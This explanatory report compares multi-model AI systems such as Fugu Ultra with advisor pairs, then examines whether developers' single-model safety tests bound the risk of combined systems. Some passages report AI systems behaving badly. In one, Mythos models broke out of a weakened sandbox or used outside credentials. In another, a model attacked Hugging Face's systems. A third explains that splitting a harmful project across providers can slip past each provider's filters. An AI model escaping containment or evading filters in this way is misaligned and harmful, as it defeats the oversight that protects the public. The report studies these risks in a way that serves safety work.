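Fugu Ultra leads on seven benchmarks, ties on one and trails on three, including both tests of long texts. It leads by only about five questions out of 2,500 on Humanity's Last Exam and two or three out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond.

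Fugu Ultra averaged 74.4 over all eleven benchmarks, and GPT-5.5, the best single model, averaged 70.5. Using the best member for each benchmark would give an average of 72.8, so more than half of Fugu Ultra's 3.9-point lead could come from choosing the right model for each kind of task.

Fugu averaged 71.9, which is also higher than GPT-5.5's average. It outscored Fugu Ultra on three benchmarks, but it sometimes chose models poorly. It scored ten points lower than Opus on SWE-Bench Pro and eight points lower than GPT-5.5 on MRCR v2, although both models were in its pool.

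### Differences between the tests

Sakana AI's announcement describes all the scores except Fugu's as reported by the models' developers, but the technical report's appendix lists other sources as well. The differences in source matter most for LiveCodeBench, where Fugu Ultra has its largest lead. Sakana AI changed its test software for that benchmark because the software had been rejecting some valid programs for the way they read their input. The single models' scores came from Vals AI's separate version of the test, so part of the lead may be due to differences in the software.

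An earlier table from Sakana AI, for the beta version of Fugu Ultra, supports this suspicion. It gives the beta the same LiveCodeBench score as the June report, 93.2, but lists 92.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 92.1 for GPT-5.4 and 90.3 for Gemini 3.1. In the June report, the newer Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score only 87.8 and 85.3, and Gemini 3.1 scores 88.5. The models are unlikely to have become that much worse at programming. Fugu Ultra's lead grew from 0.8 points to 4.7 because the other models' scores fell. In the beta table, its leads on GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Pro were also below one point.

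Two of the June comparisons, on LiveCodeBench Pro and CharXiv Reasoning, are more reliable because Sakana AI ran its own tests of the best member. Fugu Ultra leads by 2.4 points on both. Its 4.5-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro is harder to interpret, because Fugu Ultra ran in Mini-SWE-agent, a simple public harness, with up to 1,000 turns, and was compared with the score Anthropic reported for Opus. Sakana AI doesn't report a run of Opus in the same harness.

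Even the two better comparisons don't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of extra computation. Fugu Ultra may call models five times for a question that the single model answers once, and the report doesn't match calls or tokens. It also has no ablations (tests that remove one part at a time). A version of Fugu Ultra with only Opus or only GPT-5.5 in every step would show how much the mixture adds, as the single-model controls did for TRINITY and the Conductor.

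On Terminal-Bench, Fugu scored 2.0 points higher than GPT-5.5, even though it calls only one model per turn and so gets no extra attempts at each step. According to Sakana AI's records, Fugu used GPT-5.5 for most of the work and switched to Opus at difficult points in debugging. However, the gain is small, and Fugu and GPT-5.5 may have taken different numbers of turns.

### Tasks with a shared harness

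The report also describes several tasks in which the single models had the same tools and instructions as Fugu Ultra. Sakana AI calls them Model A, B and C and reassigns the labels from task to task, so readers can't tell which model came second.

In one task, each system ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. The measure was the small model's prediction error on new text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Fugu Ultra averaged 0.9774 over three runs, and the best single model averaged 0.9781. Sakana AI takes this as initial evidence that several models can outperform any one of them at such research. But the difference of 0.0007 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.0019 for Fugu Ultra and 0.0011 for the single model. The systems ran equal numbers of experiments, but Fugu Ultra could make more model calls to plan each one.

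The lead was much larger on a task involving old Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered across the page. Each system wrote a program to work out the reading order, and a search repeatedly tested and improved the program. On 25 pages annotated by an expert, Fugu Ultra's program scored 0.776 out of 1, the best single model's scored 0.642, and Fugu's scored 0.473. The report gives neither a margin of error for these scores nor the number of model calls each system made.

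In a third task, each system wrote a program to solve Rubik's cubes. Fugu Ultra's program averaged 19.72 moves over 300 cubes, and the best single model's averaged 19.76. The programs from the other two models crashed. Each model had only one attempt, so the crashes don't show how often their programs would fail.

### Early reception and later versions

The Decoder reports that early users tried Fugu Ultra on AI research, cybersecurity analysis, patent and literature searches, and reproducing scientific papers. A month after the release, the training site Build Fast with AI published *Fugu Ultra Review* (2026), which concludes that Fugu Ultra can be a clever design or an expensive way to call models that customers could call themselves, depending on the project. The review relies on Sakana AI's published scores and other people's early tests, so it adds little independent evidence about accuracy.

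The June scores may not describe the current service. Sakana AI says on the project's GitHub page that it keeps adding new models to the pool and retraining the coordinators. Customers can also exclude some models or companies, for example to meet privacy rules, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*. A customer who excludes Anthropic's models loses the best member on SWE-Bench Pro, so the score of 73.7 no longer applies.

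## Pairs of a strong and a weak model

Fugu Ultra selects the models for each request and assigns each a role. A strong-weak pairing can be much simpler, with two models in fixed roles. Both contribute to the same piece of work, unlike in most cascades.

Developers claim that pairing a strong model with a weak one beats the weak model, or comes close to the strong one for less money. More ambitiously, they claim that the pair beats the strong model working alone. Published results often support the first claim but rarely the second.

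### Planners, advisors and readers

In a planner-executor pair, the strong model works out what to do and the weak model does it. *An Empirical Study on Strong-Weak Model Collaboration for Repo-level Code Generation* (Gandhi, Naik et al., 2025) tests one such pair on bug reports from Python projects. A search program picks out up to five relevant files, and the strong model reads them along with the bug report. It then writes down where the fault is, why it occurs and how to repair it, but no code. The weak model writes the repair, using the plan and the files. The strong model never sees the repair, so it can't correct any misunderstanding of the plan.

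In an advisor pair, the weak model receives the bug report and does the work. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a tool that lets Sonnet or Haiku, the company's cheaper models, consult the more expensive Opus. Sonnet reads the files, runs the tests and edits the code. When it can't settle a decision, it calls Opus, which receives the context of the task and replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, usually in 400 to 700 tokens. Sonnet then carries on. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* lists typical times for a consultation, such as before settling on an approach, when the same error keeps returning, or before declaring the task finished. Because Sonnet decides when to call Opus, a mistake that Sonnet doesn't detect may never reach Opus.

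Pairing a weak model that reads with a strong model that answers suits questions about long documents. *Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) pairs a small model on the user's own computer with GPT-4o in the cloud. In one example, the question is what the chip company AMD's depreciation and amortisation margin was in 2015, which has to be worked out from its annual report. GPT-4o receives the question but not the report. It writes a short program that cuts the report into pieces and attaches a simple instruction to each, such as to extract the total revenue for 2015 or abstain if the figure isn't there. The local model works through the pieces in parallel, and the system discards the abstentions. GPT-4o reads the remaining answers, then either gives the margin or requests another round.

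### Twelve ways to repair software with two models

Gandhi and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, compared twelve collaboration methods on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports and other issues from 11 Python projects. The methods included planning, routers, cascades, worked examples and project summaries written by the strong model. They tested six pairs of models and ran each method once. The table shows two of the pairs, with the total cost for all 300 issues.

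| Method | o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini: solved | Cost | o3-mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 45.3% | $33.33 | 33.7% | $46.22 |
| Strong model tries once, weak model redoes invalid patches | 41.7% | $25.34 | 33.0% | $27.74 |
| Strong model plans, weak model writes the code | 29.3% | $29.68 | 25.3% | $28.59 |
| Weak model shortens the code that the strong model reads | 27.3% | $56.02 | 16.0% | $54.74 |
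| Many attempts by the weak model, solved if any is right | 21.7% | $35.31 | 25.7% | $43.01 |
| Weak model alone | 15.3% | $4.53 | 20.3% | $7.02 |

None of the twelve methods beat the strong model in any of the six pairs, but the results of several supported the modest claim. With o3-mini and Qwen, the most successful method solved two fewer issues than o3-mini alone and cost 40% less. In this method, o3-mini writes one patch, and Qwen takes over only if the patch isn't in a valid format, which happened 31% of the time. Without Qwen, the method would have solved 26.3% of the issues. Qwen's attempts therefore added almost as much as o3-mini's retries and cost much less.

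A buyer could still do better with a different single model, o4-mini, which solved 45.3% of the issues alone, 12 percentage points more than this pair, and cost $5.59 more.

Planning was poor value on these tasks. Plans from o4-mini nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's score, but the pair solved 16 percentage points fewer issues than o4-mini alone and cost only 11% less. To write a useful plan, o4-mini has to read the code and work out the solution, so most of the cost remains. The model that carries out the plan also limits how much a good plan can help. Plans from o3-mini raised the score of the smallest Qwen model, which has seven billion parameters, from 4.7% to only 8.3%.

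### A local model that reads for GPT-4o

Narayan and colleagues tested two ways for the models to communicate. In the simpler one, Minion, the local model reads the whole document and chats with GPT-4o until GPT-4o gives an answer. The other, MinionS, cuts the document into pieces. The table gives averages over three sets of questions, about financial reports, medical records and scientific papers, with Llama-8B as the local model.

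| System | Accuracy | Cloud cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, reading the whole document | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| MinionS | 70.9% | $0.042 |
| Minion | 63.0% | $0.008 |
| Llama-8B alone | 44.4% | $0 |

MinionS reached 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy for 18% of its cost. That percentage of accuracy slightly overstates the system's benefit because Llama alone scored 44.4%. MinionS closed 95% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4o, and Minion closed 66%. The costs exclude the user's hardware and electricity. Narayan and colleagues calculate that in some important conditions a pair takes up to five times as long as GPT-4o alone, but they didn't measure this.

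Minion does worse because GPT-4o tends to send complicated instructions about a long text, which small models handle badly. In a separate test with a three-billion-parameter model, splitting such instructions into single requests improved performance by 56 points. The local model also has to be capable enough, since MinionS recovered only about half of GPT-4o's accuracy with a one-billion-parameter model.

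Narayan and colleagues compare pairs of models with GPT-4o in 18 settings, combining three local models, two ways of communicating and three sets of questions. A pair scored higher than GPT-4o in one setting, by 60.0% to 59.8% on the questions about scientific papers, a difference too small to mean anything.

On the financial reports, GPT-4o answered more accurately when a keyword search supplied at least 50 short passages than when it read the entire report. Leaving out irrelevant text can therefore help a strong model, but on such questions a search program can do that without a second language model. The search-based systems fell behind at summarising novels, where the important information is spread throughout the book, while MinionS came close to GPT-4o alone.

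### Company figures from products

Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin, offers a pairing called Devin Fusion, in which a frontier model plans and reviews the work and cheaper models carry it out. ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* (2026), a summary of Cognition's own account, calls the cheaper model a "sidekick" and says the system can also switch models partway through a session.

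Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) reports scores on FrontierCode, the company's own benchmark of whether code is good enough to merge into a project. Claude Fable 5.1 alone scored 63.6 at $2.68 per task, and Devin Fusion scored 63.2 at $1.43, so the pair was 47% cheaper and slightly worse. In October, Cognition added Claude Haiku 5.5 to the available sidekicks and reported that it scores 58.4% alone on FrontierCode, so the gap between the two members can be small.

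A single model may be able to achieve some of the same savings as a pair. The cost of a FrontierCode task fell by 54% between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, mainly because Anthropic cut the price of cached tokens, the text that a model has already read earlier in the task. A typical task on Fable 5.1 involves about three million cached tokens, which cost $0.77, and 70,000 new input tokens, which cost $0.84. Passing a long history to another model can therefore be expensive, because that model has to read it as new input. Martin (2026) writes in Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that many applications can cut costs without losing performance by adjusting caching, instructions and the model's effort setting. A fair test would compare a pair with a single model after these adjustments.

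Anthropic's figures for its advisor tool also come from its own tests. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repairs in nine languages, Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. But Sonnet could use extended reasoning when it worked alone, while the pair ran with reasoning switched off and a special prompt, which may explain part of the difference in score or cost. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, an Opus advisor raised Haiku 4.5's score from 19.7% to 41.2%. That pair scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone, in relative terms, and cost 85% less.

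In the announcement, Anthropic promises results near the level of Opus, but the text gives no score for Opus alone. Anthropic recommends that customers compare the pair with Opus themselves. In its documentation, it calls the advisor a weaker fit for single questions, where there is nothing to plan, and for work that needs the stronger model's full ability at every turn.

GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, has a related feature called Rubber Duck. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* explains that the main model can send its plan, code or tests to a critic that runs on a different model. GitHub reports that Claude Sonnet with this critic closes 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and Opus, so the pair still scores below Opus alone. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* identifies the critic as GPT-5.4 and the benchmark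 as SWE-Bench Pro.

### When a weaker partner helps or hurts

The clearest cases of a pair beating its strong member come from reversed advisor pairs, in which a small model advises a large one. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small open Qwen models as advisors, rewarding them when their advice led the other model to a good answer. They used cheap models as the recipients during training, then paired the finished advisors with frontier models.

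On a tax calculation benchmark, advice from a trained advisor raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%. GPT-5.2 first attempts the calculation, the advisor comments on the attempt, and GPT-5.2 revises it. The test had only 25 problems, all from the easiest level, and the gain amounts to between four and five more correct answers per run. Having a second attempt might explain part of the gain. However, when GPT-4.1 mini went through the same steps with an untrained advisor, its score fell from 64.8% to 52.0%, while the trained advisor raised it to 76.8%. The benefit therefore seems to come from the advisor's training on 75 practice problems with known answers.

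Training helped less when the strong model already knew the subject. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, an advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score for similarity to the correct translation from 33.1 to 45.8. GPT-5's score rose only from 46.2 to 47.8. On the MATH-500 problems, an advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results. A programming advisor left Gemini 3 Pro's success rate unchanged but reduced its average number of steps by 17%, from 31.7 to 26.3. The abstract gives this reduction as 24.6%, which matches the results for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

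A weak partner can also supply information that the strong model lacks. In three further tests, Asawa and colleagues gave each imaginary user a hidden preference, such as how long a review should be, and the weak advisor models learned these preferences from the rewards. GPT-5 scored about 40% to 60% of the maximum without advice and 85% to 100% with it. Across the six tasks, advice raised the frontier model's score on five and left its success rate unchanged on the sixth.

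A weak local model can also help when documents are private. If a hospital won't send its records to a cloud service, the strong model there can't answer questions about them, so even a modest local model adds information by reading them. MinionS doesn't fully solve the privacy problem, though, because its local model still sends extracts to the cloud.

A cheap model may also help because it can make more attempts for the same money. In a talk on Devin Fusion at a 2026 AI Engineer conference, the speaker suggested that three cheap agents might explore more of a codebase than one frontier model. But Gandhi and colleagues found that when GPT-4o-mini made as many attempts as o4-mini's budget allowed, at least one was right for only 21.7% of the issues, less than half of o4-mini's score. Extra attempts are more useful for gathering facts than for solving a problem that the weak model can't solve.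 Even for gathering facts, repeating each local request in MinionS improved accuracy only at first, and beyond 16 repetitions GPT-4o had trouble picking out the correct answer.

An independent reviewer can help if it makes different mistakes from the model it checks, which is the reasoning behind Rubber Duck. GitHub (2026) later extended the feature so that Claude also reviews work by GPT models. The 74.7% figure doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from using a different model family, because a second copy of Sonnet might also have caught some of the errors. It also doesn't show whether the critic would improve Opus.

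Advice can spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on a share *s* of questions, and advice corrects a share *f* of its wrong answers but spoils a share *d* of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*f* − *sd*.

If *f* is 30% and *d* is 10%, a model with 60% accuracy improves to 66%, but one with 90% accuracy falls to 84%. The same advisor can therefore help a middling model and harm a strong one, because the strong model has more right answers that the advice can turn wrong.

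A weak model can hurt performance even more when it selects the strong model's input. Gandhi and colleagues had the weak model try to cut the code down to the relevant parts, and the strong model's score fell in all six pairs. When Qwen selected the code, o3-mini needed 5.6 calls per issue instead of 1.8, largely because its patches were more often invalid. The pair cost 18% more than o3-mini alone and solved fewer than half as many issues.

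## What capability tests by developers and regulators cover

Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and use the results to decide which safeguards a release needs. Testers can examine a model with only a prompt, the same model in a harness with tools, or a system in which it works with other models. Fugu Ultra, for example, can divide one task among models from three companies. Most published tests examine a single model, either with only a prompt or with tools, even where the developer's policy uses broader terms.

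### From AI systems to single models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It has four thresholds that call for stronger protections.

| Threshold | What reaches it |
|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | AI systems that significantly help people with basic technical training |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | AI systems that can replace scarce human experts |
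| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI systems with extensive access, on which people rely heavily, and which could plausibly carry out serious sabotage |
| Automated research | Models that could replace Anthropic's research staff, or a doubled pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation |

The first three thresholds apply to "AI systems", a term broad enough to include a combination of models. But the definition for novel weapons narrows to what a well-resourced team could do "using the model". The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so help from Claude counts in full even if a rival's current model offers the same help.

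Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It commits to reporting capability and alignment evaluations "for each in-scope model", although it may analyse similar models together. Its rules don't specify a harness, so its evaluators can choose the tools and prompts.

Anthropic also publishes an analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A customer who builds a new system from models already on sale triggers neither rule.

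Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) follows this pattern. Its argument about misalignment starts from the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2, and covers other models in a separate part. The report also covers the monitoring and sandboxes (closed environments for running software) around the models, and compares the risks of use inside and outside the company.

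The rules for Risk Reports refer to other developers' models as competitors. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own systems add little to that risk, it must describe how its models compare with competitors' models. This comparison treats a competitor's model as an alternative to Claude rather than as a model used alongside Claude in a mixed system.

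Anthropic's industry-wide recommendation for the non-novel weapons threshold is broader. A developer should make a strong argument that its products won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Taken literally, this includes people who combine Claude with another company's model, if access to Claude is what significantly raises the risk. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

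### A threshold with two answers

Anthropic's threshold for automated research can apply to more than a single model. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

A doubled pace means two normal years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the combined improvement is ninefold, and a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold improvement in a year. This test measures the outcome of research, whatever mixture of models, agents and tools the researchers use, so nobody has to work out how much each model could have done alone.

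On 9 November 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a prospectus amendment that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), who quotes the amendment in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company expects its research to go.

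Whether Anthropic assesses a particular model or its overall progress can affect outside scrutiny. Version 3.4 requires a full external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. A finding about the company's overall progress doesn't clearly put any existing model in that class. However, Anthropic's separate plan for this threshold also includes external review, without the same condition about a particular model.

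### Tests with tools and many agents

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers both the bare model and its use as an agent in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and in settings where it operated a computer. Testers left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. They used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training to test how well the model could plan and run a covert influence campaign. Such a variant refuses less often, so its score is closer to what the model can do.

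Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 can help with known chemical and biological weapons but doesn't reach the threshold for novel ones. It differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same weaknesses that kept that model below the threshold. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce experts. This inability argument covers one model and depends on that model's particular weaknesses.

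The choice of harness affects what such tests find. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy updates page that some of its earlier evaluations lacked basic techniques, including best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its reasoning). Anthropic believed that the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, and it began to track such gaps. Best-of-N uses only one model, so these tests could have missed some of what a model can do on its own. Opus 4.8 gained in a similar way when OpenRouter fused it with itself.

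A harness can also give a model the chance to misbehave. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These figures come from Anthropic and show what the models did in one setting, not everything they can do. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

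Some uses involve far more agents than an ordinary test. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic had Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system. In another demonstration, 1,000 Fable agents took 30 hours to convert a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Neither was a test for danger, but testing one agent alone might reveal little about what such a group could do. Anthropic can at least test such groups itself when all the agents are its own models.

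### Fable as a product with several models

A product sold under one model's name can combine several models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions likewise calls those versions "two configurations" of one model.

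When Fable 5.2's filters block a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Fable is therefore also a router, though this routing is meant to improve safety rather than accuracy. According to Help Net Security, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the testing organisations METR and Frontier Design examined the underlying model before release.

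Testing the underlying model is a reasonable way to assess Fable, because the replacement answers come from models that customers can also use directly. For a single question, the substitution gives them nothing they couldn't already get. In a long task, Fable could handle some steps and Opus others, so the result might differ from what either would produce alone. The filters probably make the combination safer than unrestricted Mythos, but this depends on how well they work over the whole task.

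### OpenAI's framework and proposed laws

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. It tracks three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That document describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach (OpenAI, 2026).

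Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in it. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face's systems and the company found that another model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's protections by stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse after release.

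GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes developers' policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If lawmakers copy what developers assess as well as how they assess it, the law will also focus on individual models.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a recent proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also carry out compulsory tests, and regulators could block training, internal use or commercial release if they found the risk unacceptable. These duties begin when a company trains or deploys a new model, so they may not apply to a company that combines existing models.

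### The duties of companies that combine models

Anthropic's policy binds only Anthropic, and its recommendations for the industry concern frontier developers. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must provide risk analyses, without creating unnecessary work for smaller developers. The recommendations would cover a company that builds an orchestrator only if those third parties defined "frontier developer" to include it.

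Sakana AI is a difficult case. It trained a model to direct the others, but the Conductor, which Fugu Ultra builds on, has only seven billion parameters. The orchestrator probably wouldn't count as "frontier" by size or training cost, though the company's own scores give some reason to include Fugu Ultra based on performance. OpenRouter's Fusion fits the definition even less well, because it combines models that other companies have already trained.

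The developers of the member models keep some control over a combined system, because their safeguards can still work inside it. Fable 5's filters, for example, blocked some of OpenRouter's research tasks. But an orchestrator may divide a project into several requests and send them to different companies. Each company's filters check only the part that company receives, and a harmful project could be made up of parts that each look harmless. Only the company running the orchestrator, or the customer, has the whole plan.

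### Arguments over the unit

Testing one model at a time makes it clear who is responsible. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the possibility of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. The developer can also run tests that its customers can't. For example, Anthropic can train a helpful-only variant of Opus and switch off its production safeguards, while ordinary customers get the version with those safeguards.

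A single-model rule also keeps the number of tests manageable. The 33 models in Li and colleagues' routing benchmark form 528 pairs and 5,456 groups of three, and each group can be run with different roles, instructions or orders. Sakana AI keeps adding models and retraining its coordinators, so a test of one version could soon be out of date. These are strong reasons not to test every combination, but a developer could still test a new model alongside a few of the strongest other models on the market.

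Another advantage is that developers can estimate what a release adds to the models already available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model "does not advance our capability frontier" compared with the company's stronger models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Fable 5 in a similar way. If a stronger model is already available and poses little risk, a weaker one seems unlikely to create a new danger.

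That reasoning works for people who use one model at a time. In the ten-question example, an oracle choosing between A and B scores 80%. Adding C raises the score to 90% because only C answers question 9 correctly, even though C is weaker than A and no better than B. A developer could truthfully report that C didn't advance the frontier and still overlook what it adds to a group. Real systems capture only part of such gains, so the effect of a weaker release will often be small.

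Software security tests can measure how much one model adds to others. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, a security firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found were missed by every other frontier model the firm had tested. That fraction estimates what Mythos adds to the others, though the firm is unnamed and the figure comes through Anthropic. To estimate what the others could add to Mythos, testers would count the confirmed bugs that Mythos missed and at least one other model found.

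The main objection to assessing models one at a time is that nobody is required to assess the combined system. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each test their own model in Fugu Ultra's pool without testing how the three work together. Sakana AI can test the whole system, but as a customer it would normally have to leave the other companies' safeguards on. Anthropic could buy access to GPT-5.5 and Gemini and test them with an unrestricted Opus, but the other two models would still have their safeguards. Measuring the system's full capability would require all three developers to give the same tester access to versions without safeguards.

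## Whether tests of one model bound a system that contains it

If nobody can easily test a mixed system without its safeguards, a regulator may want to rely on tests of the models inside it. The inference would run like this:

1. Model A scores below the danger threshold.
2. The system contains A and other models.
3. Therefore the system is below the threshold.

A model's score below a threshold does not show that a system containing it will also score below the threshold, because the system's score also depends on the other models and how the system combines them. Even if every model scores below the threshold, the system might not. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe by itself.

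If one model can do something harmful, so can any system that can give that model the task and return its answer. Tests of single models can therefore show that a system is dangerous, but showing that it is safe requires further assumptions. Those assumptions depend on whether the system returns one member's whole answer, writes a new answer, or lets the members take turns within a task.

### Selection and synthesis

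Suppose the threshold is 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, and that model A solves 30% of them and model B solves 25%. A system that always picks a correct answer when either model produces one would solve 30% if B succeeds only where A does, and 55% if they never succeed on the same task. A regulator can't determine from the two scores alone which side of the threshold the system is on.

Testers can bound a system that selects between its members' answers if they have every member's results on every task. If A and B both fail the same 65% of the tasks, the system can solve at most 35%, the 1 − β ceiling. The results have to cover as many attempts as the system makes, with the same tools, because A may solve more tasks in ten attempts than in one. The testers also need enough tasks. If 35 out of 100 are solved by at least one model, the upper 95% limit on the true share is about 44%, so the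 system could still be over the threshold.

Synthesis needs another premise, because an aggregator can be right when every member is wrong. If it succeeds on a share *s* of those tasks, the system's accuracy can be as high as

(1 − β) + β*s*.

With a ceiling of 35%, β is 65%. In Farmanfarmaian's main experiment, the aggregating model was right in 15.5% of the cases where all the candidates were wrong. At that rate, the limit would rise to 45%, which is above the threshold.

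Testing the aggregator alone would not reveal *s*. In Farmanfarmaian's constructed task, a model scored zero alone but 76.7% when given two half-right candidate answers. At that rate, the limit would be 85%. To measure *s*, testers have to run the aggregator on the members' actual answers, which means testing the combined system.

### Ten steps and two models

The inference fails most badly when models alternate within a task. Suppose a task has ten steps and one failed step ruins it. A succeeds with probability 0.95 on five of the steps and 0.3 on the other five, and B has the opposite strengths. The chance that either model finishes the task alone is

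0.95⁵ × 0.3⁵ = 0.0019,

or about 0.2%. If the system gives every step to the better model, the chance is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.599,

or about 60%.

When each model attempts the whole task once, at least one of them finishes 0.4% of the time. A ceiling based on that figure would be too low by a factor of about 160. This doesn't contradict Chen's proof, which covers only systems whose output is one member's answer. Here the finished work contains five steps by A and five by B, and neither model would have produced it alone.

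If both models attempt 100 such tasks once each, there is a 69% chance that the testers see no successes. They could then say with 95% confidence that a perfect selector would solve fewer than 3% of such tasks. Although they would be right about the selector, the alternating pair would still solve 60%.

The 60% figure depends on three assumptions: the steps are independent, the system always gives each step to the model that is better at it, and each model can continue the other's work without loss. The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time.

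| Assumption | One model alone | The pair |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.2% | 60% |
| System picks the better model for a step 90% of the time | 0.2% | 29% |
| System picks the better model for a step 80% of the time | 0.2% | 14% |
| System picks a model at random for each step | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Nine hand-offs between models, each 95% reliable | 0.2% | 38% |
| Each model passes or fails its five strong steps together, and its five weak steps together | 28.5% | 90% |

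Mistakes in assigning steps greatly reduce the success rate because their effects multiply over ten steps. Even so, choosing a model at random for each step succeeds almost five times as often as using either model alone. In the last row, the steps are no longer independent. A single model does much better there because its failures fall on the same tasks, which reduces the pair's advantage to about threefold. The whole-task ceiling there is 49%, still far below the pair's 90%.

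Testers would need each member's results on each step to bound an alternating system's performance. In the original example, at least one model succeeds on each of the ten steps with probability 0.965, so a system that tries every model once per step and keeps a correct result whenever there is one finishes 70% of the tasks (0.965¹⁰). That limit holds only for these ten steps. An orchestrator may divide the task differently, and the division can make the steps easier, as it did for a small model in Narayan and colleagues' tests.

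Extra computation could replace B in some cases. Without a way to check single steps, A would need about 485 complete attempts for a 60% chance of finishing at least once, and someone would have to recognise the successful attempt. If a program can check each step, A can retry the steps it fails. Allowing up to nine tries raises its chance on a weak step from 30% to 96%, with an average of about three tries per weak step. A alone then finishes 63% of the tasks. But if A succeeded on a weak step only 1% of the time, it would need about 300 tries to reach 95%, and if it never succeeded, retrying would not help.

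*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which neither system can reach the goal without the other. The paper lists a system's capabilities and the rules by which some make others available, a method on which Spera's company has a provisional patent. In a travel example, a system can issue an itinerary only if it has booked both a flight and a hotel. An agent that can book only flights and an agent that can book only hotels each fail alone but succeed together. If the joint result were dangerous, both agents would still have passed separate checks.

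Spera admits that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. In this model, combining safe members is safe if no dangerous result requires capabilities held by different members. But such joint requirements are common in ordinary work. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools. The recordings don't show how common they are in dangerous tasks.

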